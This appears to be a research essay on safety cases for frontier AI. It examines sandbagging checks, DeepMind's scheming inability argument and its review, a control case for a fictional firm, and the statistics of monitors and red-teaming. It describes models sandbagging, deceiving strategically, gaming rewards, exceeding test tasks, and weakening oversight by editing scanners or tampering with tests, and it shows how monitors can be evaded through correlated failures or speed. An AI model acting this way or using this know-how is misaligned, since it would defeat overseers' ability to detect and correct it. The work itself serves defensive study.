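A model can recognise a test without its score changing, and the evidence that recognition affects behaviour is mixed. In the work behind OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers edited models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they removed thoughts about being tested and fell when they added them. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that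 they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Most of this research concerns how well models behave, and its results may not carry over to tests of what they can do. A model that recognizes an ability test could even score higher, if it uses its knowledge of the test to cheat. Recognition is therefore not proof of sandbagging. But a developer can no longer argue, as it could in 2024, that models lack the means to sandbag selectively.

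### What a fine-tuning check can show

The template's main evidence against sandbagging is fine-tuning (E8.3). Training a model on correct solutions should make it hard for the model to keep producing wrong ones. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could resist this only after a sudden jump in ability, so they advise watching for such jumps.

Taylor and colleagues tested the check in a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The opposing team spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, prompting the models and reading their internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than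 random guessing would on average.

Training did, however, work well at restoring hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the test task brought both sandbaggers back to full performance. It also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score after training doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. A developer making an inability case can still compare the higher score with the danger threshold, because the case doesn't depend on why the first score was lower. This may overstate the risk if attackers have no way to fine-tune the model, but the developer can't tell ordinary learning from recovered ability, so the higher score is safer to use.

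The check has limits that matter for the strongest models. Training on different tasks did not restore the hidden ability, so testers need correct solutions to the same kind of task they are worried about. The team in the contest got its solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A developer testing the strongest model available must have people write the solutions instead. This is feasible for apprentice-level hacking but much harder for tasks at the limit of expert skill. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ability may be easier to restore in models with a trained-in password than in models that sandbag without having been trained to.

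Fine-tuning isn't necessarily the strongest check. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that intervenes on selected attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. It recovered more hidden ability than the methods that retrain a model's weights, while training far fewer parameters. A model that passed last year's best check may have hidden abilities that a newer check would reveal, so the evidence for C8.2 also goes out of date.

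### A cause that the template leaves out

Claim C8.x is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes another reason, which outside testers of Claude Fable 5 ran into in June 2026. Anthropic's safeguards intercepted test questions that looked dangerous. Testers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. A tester who missed that entry would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

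More effort from the tester wouldn't solve this problem. A careful tester could search the logs and find that the safeguards had blocked a question, but the model still wouldn't have received it. The developer can avoid the problem by testing a version without safeguards, which an inability argument requires anyway. Independent reviewers can do this only if the developer gives them access. Otherwise, the low scores they record may be evidence only that the safeguards work.

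### How much margin is left

The following figures are illustrative. A model becomes dangerous at a score of 40% on a set of hacking tasks, and at release it scores 25%. The margin is 15 points. Four months later somebody publishes a scaffold that adds 8 points to similar models. If the gain carries over, the developer's model now scores 33% and the margin is 7 points:

40 − (25 + 8) = 7

The case still holds, but more than half of its margin is gone. Another scaffold as good as this one, or smaller improvements that add up to 8 points, would bring the score to 41%. A larger token budget that gave the average FrontierMath gain of about 12 points would bring it to 45%, although gains from different sources may overlap and add up to less than the sum of each gain measured alone.

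The developer should first run the new scaffold on its own model, because the 33% is only a projection. Starace found that a scaffold that helps one company's models may do little for another's. Even if the model does solve 33 of 100 independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 42%, which includes the danger threshold. The developer would need about 175 tasks to bring the upper end of the interval down to 40%.

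Suppose the new measurement confirms 33%. The score has risen 8 points in four months, or 2 points a month, and at that rate the remaining 7 points would last three and a half months. A case meant to cover a year would fail after seven and a half months. Since gains come in jumps, three and a half months is too long to wait before testing again. The developer might schedule the next full test in two months and bring it forward if anyone publishes another substantial improvement. Meanwhile, it could start work on a control argument.

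### Candidate indicators

An indicator is a measurement that shows whether an assumption still holds. For C8.1, the natural choice is how much the newest public scaffold improves the unchanged model's performance on the original tasks. The developer should try several scaffolds and keep the best score for each level of difficulty. In Starace's study, the simple loop was Claude Opus 4.7's best scaffold on the easier tasks but its worst on the harder ones once crashed runs were left out. A developer who tested only the newest scaffold could therefore have missed the model's best performance. The indicator can't detect secret improvements, so a low reading does not justify using up the whole margin.

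The gap between scores before and after fine-tuning is relevant to both C8.1 and C8.2. A large gap means the original score was too low, whatever the reason. A small gap is reassuring only if the fine-tuning would have raised the score of a model that was underperforming. The developer can check this by applying the same fine-tuning to a copy of the model that it has taught to underperform. The developer should repeat the measurement for each new version of the model, and when better training data or a stronger method appears.

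To check whether the model scores differently when it recognizes a test, the developer gives it the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work, and compares the results. Small changes in presentation can distort the comparison. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's score on a test of bias rose from 90% to 99% when researchers removed the multiple-choice options from the same questions. The two versions should have the same format and differ only in the cues that suggest a test. The developer can also use harmless tasks of similar difficulty as a control. If scores drop in the obvious test only when the task is dangerous, sandbagging becomes a more likely explanation than formatting.

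## The assumptions in a scheming inability case

A scheming case is about harm that the model causes by itself, by covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The cyber case is about misuse, in which a person intends and causes the harm with the model's help. Honest mistakes don't count as scheming, because the model makes them without pursuing such a goal.

Google DeepMind published a case of this kind in May 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally. They suppose that the model's goals are bad and argue that it lacks the skill to act on them.

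### The argument, premise by premise

The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to pursue a hidden aim without arousing suspicion. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out relevant facts about its own setting, such as who checks its output, and to use them. Write H for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled people, and A for basic situational awareness. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lays it out, the argument is then

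H → S ∧ A

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one of them, so it cannot cause severe harm. The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the premises.

Phuong and colleagues base the need for stealth on a comparison with employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled staff from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good at concealment as those people. The argument holds only if ordinary oversight has in fact prevented severe harm by insiders, the company watches its AI agents at least as closely as its staff, and the agents resemble staff in the ways that matter to oversight.

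Phuong and colleagues base the need for situational awareness on expert opinion, citing a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. The reviewers found that these works support the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but do not establish how much. Ngo and colleagues also describe failures that require no awareness, such as a model that learns to game its reward. These failures are a problem for DeepMind's broad headline claim, but hardly for a claim limited to scheming, because a model can hardly hide its actions from people if it isn't aware that anyone is watching.

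DeepMind has to show only that one ability is missing, so having two sets of tests makes the case look stronger than either set would alone. A developer that is 80% sure its model lacks stealth and 80% sure it lacks awareness could be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), but only if the two doubts were independent. They aren't, because both sets of results come from the same kind of test, and a model that was sandbagging could do so on both.

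The reviewers would prefer DeepMind to show that a model lacks both abilities, because a model with only one might still do harm. A model without awareness could find the information it needs in its prompt, and a model without stealth could talk staff into relaxing their oversight. Showing that both are missing is much harder, and with the same figures the developer could be only 64% sure of it.

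### What the tests measured

Phuong and colleagues were worried about three kinds of sabotage, in which a model damages the company's code, its research or its decisions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two of the tests they wrote. In a stealth test called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works as a customer support agent and has to resolve as many tickets as it can while following rules about how to handle them. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules when it won't be caught. In an awareness test called Max Tokens, a setting severely limits how much the model can write at once, and the task needs a longer answer. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the setting.

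Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five stealth tests and two of eleven awareness tests, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro later solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests, which Google considers similar performance.

These scores are low, but it is unclear how low they need to be. For stealth, the standard is human performance, but Phuong and colleagues had only a few noisy human results, which they advised readers to take "with a pinch of salt". In their study of the fictional company RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues note that the comparison is inverted on two of the five tests, which apparently means the model did better than the people. For awareness, DeepMind had to choose a pass rate, and the reviewers object that the choice was arbitrary.

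Phuong and colleagues had already named 10 of the 20 defeaters that the reviewers later listed. Five concern the tests, which may be too hard or too specific to reveal the skill that real sabotage takes, or may understate what the model can do. The other five concern the comparison with employees. An AI might act faster than its overseers, get more chances to do harm, or have a superhuman skill, such as coding, that makes concealment less necessary. The company might also watch the AI less closely than it watches staff, because the AI writes too much code to check or because checking costs money.

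### Three counter-cases

Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create. Each reviewer first read the paper alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people defending their own work.

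The reviewers wrote counter-cases against three important parts of the argument: DeepMind's use of test results, its focus on the model rather than the company, and its reliance on human oversight. A counter-case is a structured argument that the developer has not justified its conclusion, and it does not have to show that harm will occur.

The counter-case about test results reveals the assumption that a model that fails the tests would also be unable to scheme in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests give real support. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to get prohibited content past an automated filter. They count two others as weak evidence against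 DeepMind's claim. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being caught, although the reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

The tests also leave out much of what surrounds a model in use. The reviewers described an internal deployment as having 11 components, including memory, tools, permissions and human reviewers, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model. That slightly overstates the gap, because Google gave at least Gemini 3 Pro a scaffold that helped it plan and reflect. But a single test session can't show what a model with persistent memory would learn about its surroundings over weeks of work. An engineer might also give the model broad credentials or internal security documents, which it would then not need to discover.

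The reason a model fails also matters. It might fail Max Tokens because it doesn't understand its situation, or because it gives up too soon. In the second case, a better scaffold could fix the problem without improving the model's awareness, and the developer would lose its evidence.

The reviewers judge the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacks the skills the tests measure, and weak evidence that it lacks the skills that matter in deployment. That seems fair. But they also note that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this through testing alone. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out every inability argument that relies on tests, including DeepMind's.

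The counter-case about the company exposes assumptions that no test of the model can support. Test results apply only to the version tested, but developers update models between major releases. The results would also be worthless if the model had tampered with the testing software, which it could do if it helps to write that software. No one can infer from a model's scores that managers will keep paying for oversight, or that the staff who run it are competent. The reviewers note that in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, testing the product is never enough on its own.

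### Oversight and two accidents

The counter-case about oversight is the most damaging because DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on that oversight. Phuong and colleagues refer to "default oversight" without describing how it works in practice. The reviewers could not establish who approves an agent's work, how quickly anyone could intervene, or how staff would shut the agent down. They also could not tell whether internal use meant use at DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

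AI agents are harder to oversee than employees. They work faster and can produce more than anyone has time to read. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they may all make the same error at once. The people who check the agents' work get tired of alerts and come to trust the agents. A misaligned model might also weaken the oversight. The reviewers imagine a model that edits a code scanner to skip certain files. The edit does no harm until months later, when a more capable successor exploits the gap.

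DeepMind's diagram includes the premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in the paper, with no formal threat model or worked examples. They also searched for counter-examples to that reasoning and chose two accidents.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases an ordinary change got through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

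Knight Capital is the weaker example. DeepMind doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight's loss was less than half the financial threshold, while the estimate for CrowdStrike is well above it.

DeepMind's premise is false if taken literally, because people under ordinary oversight have caused severe harm. Even if DeepMind meant only deliberate harm, the CrowdStrike accident is still relevant because it shows that a single accepted change can cause severe harm. A saboteur could submit the same faulty update on purpose, and a reviewer who misses an accidental error would probably miss an identical deliberate one. The saboteur would not need to be especially good at concealment, since the change would look like a mistake.

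It is harder to infer from accidents how often sabotage would succeed, because companies make enormous numbers of software changes and only the disastrous ones become famous. A saboteur would have to know in advance which flaw would go undetected and do great damage, which requires expertise even if little stealth is needed. The saboteur might also need several attempts, each of which could leave traces for investigators.

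The record of deliberate harm by employees isn't ideal evidence either, because it depends on motive as well as oversight. Few people want to do a billion dollars' worth of damage to their employer, and the threat of prison may deter those who do. If sabotage is rare for these reasons, that is little reassurance about an AI that wanted to do harm and didn't fear punishment.

The most relevant example would be a deliberate, covert act under ordinary oversight. The reviewers briefly mention one in an appendix: the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed huge unauthorised positions. This case refutes DeepMind's premise only if the trader lacked "top human-level" stealth, a term that Phuong and colleagues don't define precisely. If anyone who escapes detection counts as top-level, no example could refute the premise. If the term means something stricter,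 DeepMind has to explain why a less gifted saboteur would fail.

### An inability case that depends on control

How much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching. The inequality for the cyber case, s + g < t, can be adapted to show this. Here s is the model's measured stealth, g is the possible gain in stealth, and the danger level t depends partly on the quality of oversight, O:

s + g < t(O)

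If the company cuts back on code review, t falls, and the stealth branch of the argument can fail even though the model has not changed.

Barrett and colleagues met this problem in August 2026, when they tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for RobotCorp. They suggest that the supposed inability case was "in fact a control case", because a customer acquires the model but not the oversight that DeepMind was relying on. Two of them had worked on the April review, so their view is not independent of it. The reviewers had noticed the confusion between inability and control on their first reading, but had not pursued it.

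The label matters because a control argument needs red-team evidence that the safeguards work. DeepMind tested the model but reported no test of its oversight. The RobotCorp team found that no measurement could support or undermine the inherited assumption about oversight. They replaced it with a detection rate, the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company's checks catch.

Clymer and colleagues' standard requires an argument for inability on unmonitored servers, which DeepMind did not make. DeepMind's label can still be defended, because every inability claim assumes something about the model's surroundings, and "default oversight" suggests ordinary management rather than special safeguards. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone will be able to meet Clymer and colleagues' requirement for the most capable models. They point to the stealth and situational awareness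 that an OpenAI agent displayed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Research or a deployment decision

DeepMind made these criticisms possible by publishing the argument, many of its weaknesses and the tests. The reviewers call the case more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model and say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

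The reviewers also judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, though it may not have been part of one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on it or regarded it as research. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe AI risks, offers some evidence that it was research. Its capability levels for misalignment are "exploratory and intended for illustration only", with no explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google also did not plan to rely on inability for long. Under the version in force when the case appeared, it would turn to automated monitoring once a model had the relevant reasoning ability.

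The argument has nevertheless influenced at least one judgement about a released model. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model's stealth and situational awareness were not strong enough. An argument used in this way needs to be sound, even if the company calls it exploratory.

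If the inability argument is doubtful, a model's tendencies matter more. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* leaves them out, which is reasonable as long as the model can't do the harm. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios and that reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5 models.

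The policy has since moved closer to a control approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets a level of stealth and situational awareness above which the company can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. The model needs only enough stealth to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds far less demanding than top human-level stealth. Once a model reaches this level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and may consider the model's tendencies, its abilities and the defences around it. Google requires a full safety case only at higher levels, such as the ability to automate the work of its AI research teams.

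### More assumptions to track

DeepMind's case has a hidden dependence on oversight, so the list of assumptions to monitor extends beyond the model's stealth and situational awareness. A developer who took the case to be purely about inability would retest those two capabilities and might track little else.

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The model lacks stealth or situational awareness | Further training, a better scaffold or a persistent memory |
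| The company watches AI agents at least as closely as staff | Agents produce more than people can read, or managers remove approval steps to save time |
| The model cannot weaken its own oversight | The model starts to write or edit monitors, logs or tests |
| Agents have only the access that the case allows | An engineer grants broad credentials, or another team starts using the model |
| The version in use is the version tested | The developer updates the model between major releases |

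Commercial pressure can weaken the case on both sides of the inequality. Customers want agents that plan well and understand their surroundings, so developers are working to improve some of the abilities the model must lack for the case to hold. Meanwhile, as agents prove reliable, staff tend to check them less. The reviewers describe how a team might start by using an agent for unit tests and documentation, then give it the work of senior engineers, and eventually lose its understanding of its own software. This could happen even if the model never schemes. Repeating the stealth tests would not reveal the decline in oversight, because they measure only the model. The developer would have to examine its own records, for example to see how many of the agent's changes a person had read before approving them.

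## The assumptions in a control case: reliable monitors and sufficient red-teaming

DeepMind's case depended on oversight that the company had not tested. A control argument explicitly depends on oversight, so its author has to show that the safeguards work against a model that is trying to defeat them. Finished examples are hard to find. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as a goal the company was still working towards. Barrett and colleagues' case for RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company, is also unfinished, but it is detailed enough to show what a control argument has to assume.

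### RobotCorp's argument

The top claim is that RobotCorp's coding agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Barrett and colleagues define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They count harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, so code written in those three months could make the claim false years later. They do not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything, and they list this as a weakness.

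The team divides the allowance equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't, giving each 1 in 20,000. It splits the second share equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The team assigned malice and mistakes to separate cases that it did not write. Some division of this kind is unavoidable. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that showing a model cannot take one dangerous action is not a complete safety case.

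A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting directly on the company's own systems, such as its finances. The draft says that the team has not yet divided the scheming allowance between these two routes, but its claim about the robots' code already uses the full 1 in 40,000, leaving nothing for the other route. A later draft could easily correct this, but the code would then have to meet a stricter target.

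Three lines of argument support the claim about code. One is DeepMind's inability argument, which the team regards as flawed and expects to delete. Another is that physical limits on the robot will prevent harm even if its software is bad. The last is that checks on the agent's code will stop harmful changes before they enter the product. Without the inability argument, the case comes down to a product:

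probability of harm ≤ n × m × f

Here n is the number of harmful changes the agent attempts in three months, m is the share that the code checks miss, and f is the chance that a missed change also defeats the physical limits. The team assumes that the agent is misaligned, so it cannot argue that n is zero. Suppose n is 1 and m is 1%. To stay within 1 in 40,000, the physical limits may fail for at most one in 400 missed changes (0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025). If the agent makes ten attempts, the limits may fail for at most one in 4,000. The developer also has to estimate f from changes that the checks missed, because those may be the ones the physical limits handle worst.

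For the claim about code checks, the team imagines an agent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows how the review works, but cannot alter the systems that carry it out. Against this agent, the checks must stop at least a share E of the harmful changes that testers plant, with few enough false alarms for the developers to tolerate. This detection rate replaced DeepMind's premise about oversight.

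Nobody has measured this rate yet, so E has no value, and the team marks all the evidence for the code checks as still to be gathered. Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision that the case supports. It now helps RobotCorp's head of product development decide whether to pay for more work on the controls, and a decision about deployment would come later.

### Eighteen defeaters

Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters: four against the control argument, eleven against the inability argument and three against the structure of the case. They rate six as high, ten as moderate, one as low and one as a structural problem for the inability branch.

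| Defeater rated high | Part of the case |
|---|---|
| The AI acts faster than oversight can respond, whether or not it is stealthy | Control |
| The safeguards share a way of failing | Control |
| The model recognises a test and changes its behaviour | Inability (rated high for this branch only) |
| The evidence on stealth and on situational awareness comes from the same kind of test | Inability |
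| Tools, memory or a scaffold give the model stealth that it lacked in the tests | Inability |
| Continued use of the agent changes employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee | Structure |

Deleting the inability argument would remove eleven defeaters, including three of the six rated high. The remaining case would be shorter and more honest, but it would depend entirely on controls that nobody has measured.

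The defeater about speed does not require the agent to hide anything. An agent could do harm in full view of the logs and still succeed if it finished before anyone read them. Write d for the time until someone detects the harmful act, r for the time the response takes, and h for the time until the harm is done. The safeguards prevent the harm only if

d + r < h

A faster agent shortens h. Hiring more reviewers may reduce d, but people can't keep pace with software indefinitely. RobotCorp avoids this problem for code by holding each change until the checks are complete. The agent's speed then matters much less, because a change can't affect a robot while the change is on hold. This does not cover problems that staff discover after accepting the code, or actions that the agent takes directly on the company's systems. Barrett and colleagues still list the defeater as unresolved, which seems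 right.

The team argues that the code checks will work if they cover every change, have different blind spots, consider changes together as well as singly, and lead to a fast enough response. The defeater about shared failure concerns a side-claim, which says that these four properties are jointly sufficient only if no two of them can fail for the same reason. The team has not ruled out such shared failures. For instance, an overworked security department could be slow both to respond to alarms and to extend the checks to new projects, so response and coverage would fail together.

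The team says that the defeater about recognising a test does not apply to the control branches, because the checks examine the code an agent writes and do not depend on its test scores. This is true if people write the harmful changes that testers plant. But if testers ask the model to write them, a model that recognises the exercise could write poor ones, which would make E too high.

The team also examined ten defeaters about oversight and marked four as cancelled. All four questioned whether a human reviewer can outdo the agent, and the new argument no longer includes that claim. But the difficulty remains, because whether the checks can stop an agent that programs better than any of the reviewers now depends on E, which is unknown.

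### What makes a monitor reliable

The claim that a monitor works combines several assumptions, which can fail separately. A developer needs to know what share of harmful acts the monitor detects, how often it raises false alarms, how many alarms people can review, how quickly they can respond, and whether the monitor fails on the same cases as the other safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, recommends spelling out assumptions like these. Its examples are that a model's written reasoning is faithful, that the red team is expert, and that the monitor does not collude with the model it watches.

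The detection rate is the hardest to establish, because a developer can calculate it only from harmful acts it already knows about. When AISI built a monitor to spot models cheating in its tests, it estimated the miss rate from examples of cheating that people had identified. It treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since the monitor might miss other instances. Even the estimated miss rate may be too low, because the examples would leave out any cheating too subtle for people to notice. OpenAI has a similar problem with its coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real-world traffic without more targeted testing.

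The rate also depends on the model being monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing and whether it will cause harm. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

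False alarms matter because people have to deal with them. Suppose an agent submits 10,000 changes a month, of which 10 are harmful, and the staff have time to examine 100 alarms properly. The developer can set the monitor to be more sensitive or more selective:

| | Sensitive setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Harmless changes flagged, out of 9,990 | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
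| Total alarms | 209 | 108 |
| Share of alarms that staff can examine | 48% | 93% |
| Harmful changes that staff examine, on average | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The sensitive setting has the better detection rate, 90% against 80%, but staff find fewer harmful changes with it because they leave more than half of the alarms unread. A safety case that quoted only the 90% would be accurate but misleading. The example assumes that staff choose alarms at random and recognise every harmful change they examine. Reading the most serious alarms first would help, if the monitor can rank them by seriousness. But about 96% of the alarms at the sensitive setting are false, and people who see that many false alarms tend to stop looking closely.

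The number of alarms can also grow while both error rates stay the same. If the agent's output doubles, the number of alarms doubles too, so the selective setting produces about 216 alarms for the same 100 slots. The share of harmful changes that staff examine then falls from 74% to 37%. Retesting the monitor or the model would not reveal the problem, because neither has changed.

A correct alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it soon enough. Dassanayake and colleagues build this into their definition of a control argument for manipulation, which requires safeguards to intercept the attempt before it leads to an unacceptable outcome. Timing also mattered in one of AISI's cyber tests, where agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused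 its riskiest cyber tests and, before resuming them, tightened limits on internet access and introduced monitoring of tests while they run. Live monitoring gives staff a chance to stop an incident that they could otherwise only explain afterwards from the records.

### Two monitors that fail together

Developers often respond to doubts about one monitor by adding another. How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether the two miss the same things.

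Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful acts. Out of 1,000 such acts, monitor A misses 100. If B's failures are unrelated to A's, B catches 90 of those 100, and the pair misses 10 in all, or 1%. If B fails on exactly the cases that A fails on, it catches none of them, and the pair misses 100, or 10%. The developer has then paid for two monitors and got the protection of one. In general,

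P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

and the last term can be anywhere from 0 to 1. It would be 0 if B caught everything that A missed, which is better than independence.

Real pairs of monitors are likely to fall between these extremes, and even a weak correlation between their failures can raise the joint miss rate substantially. For two monitors with the same miss rate m, whose failures have correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is m² + ρm(1 − m). If m is 10% and ρ is 0.2, this gives 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 2.8%, nearly three times the 1% for independent monitors.

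There are several reasons to expect some correlation between monitors' failures. Two monitors may use the same underlying model, or different models that learned from similar data. Some harmful acts are also harder to recognise than others, for people as well as machines. Barrett and colleagues add that tools for checking the coding agent's code may have the same blind spots if the agent helped to write them, and would therefore leave such tools out when counting RobotCorp's independent checks.

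A developer can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by giving both the same planted cases and counting those that both miss, but this takes a large test. With 300 cases and independent monitors, the developer would expect about three joint misses. Three out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of 0.2% to 2.9% at 95% confidence, so the developer could not distinguish independence from a correlation of 0.2.

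The second monitor also adds false alarms. If staff investigate every alarm from either monitor, and each monitor flags a different 1% of harmless changes, false alarms double. Once staff are at full capacity, adding a second monitor that is highly correlated with the first could make the arrangement worse.

### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get past the safeguards and none succeeds. If the true chance of success were p per attempt, the chance of seeing no successes would be

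(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 1%. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 3,000 failures would lower it to 0.1%.

A bound of 1% per attempt may be much weaker than it sounds. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. RobotCorp's allowance for scheming is 1 in 40,000. Testers would need to see about 120,000 failed attacks in a row to meet it through red-teaming alone, even if the agent made only one attempt.

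The physical limits on the robot reduce the amount of testing needed. If they fail no more than once in 400 times, a 1% miss rate is low enough for one attempt, and about 300 failed attacks are enough to support that rate. The developer would also need roughly 1,200 successful trials of the physical limits to support the 1-in-400 figure, and each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. Still, running 1,500 tests is practicable, while running 120,000 probably isn't, which is a strong reason to build a control case on more than one kind of safeguard.

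The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the safeguards will face. If one tester tries 300 small variations on a single idea, they may provide little more evidence than one attempt. The number of attempts also doesn't show how the safeguards would perform against a different kind of attack.

### Attacks that nobody tried

Red-team coverage is how much of the space of realistic attacks the testers tried, and a safety case needs to treat it as an assumption of its own. Let c be the share of future attacks that resemble the ones in the test. The overall success rate is then

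c × (rate for the kinds tried) + (1 − c) × (rate for the kinds not tried)

If c is 90% and the rate for the kinds tried is at most 1%, those kinds contribute at most 0.9%. But the developer has no evidence about the rate for the untried kinds, which could be 100%, so the overall bound is 10.9%. Increasing the test from 300 attempts to 300,000 would lower it only to about 10%. To lower it further, the testers have to try new kinds.

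Even this is optimistic if the opponent is capable, because it assumes a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who can find out what works will choose the kinds of attack that the testers overlooked, so c will fall towards zero and the weakest point will matter more than the average.

The choice of test attacks can determine whether a monitor appears reliable. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured miss rates from 0.5% to more than 20% for a monitor OpenAI had formerly used, depending only on which attacks they tried. A developer that tested only the attacks this monitor rarely missed could have reported that it was excellent. Griffin and colleagues conclude that a miss rate needs a separate argument for why the test attacks are informative about real use, and that making this argument convincingly is still an open problem.

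A developer can't list the attacks that nobody has thought of, so it has to look for indirect signs that red-teaming has missed some. One sign is that a new red team succeeds quickly where the old one had stopped succeeding. Another is that the success rate is still rising when the testers run out of time. The developer can also sort the attacks into kinds and count the kinds that occur only once. If there are 10 such kinds among 200 attacks, a standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next attack is of a new kind at about 10 in 200, or 5%. That estimate applies only to the team that produced the 200 attacks. People with other training might come up with new kinds far more often, so a new team is usually more informative than extra hours from the existing one.

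Real use can reveal gaps in a monitor that no exercise would. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four ways the company checks its internal monitors: recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. Simulated attacks and red-teaming are limited by what the testers can imagine. Incidents and audits avoid this limit, but developers learn from an incident only after something has gone wrong, and an audit can miss rare harms. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and find nothing harmful, this shows that fewer than about 0.3% of sessions are harmful, which does not rule out a harm that occurs in one session in a million.

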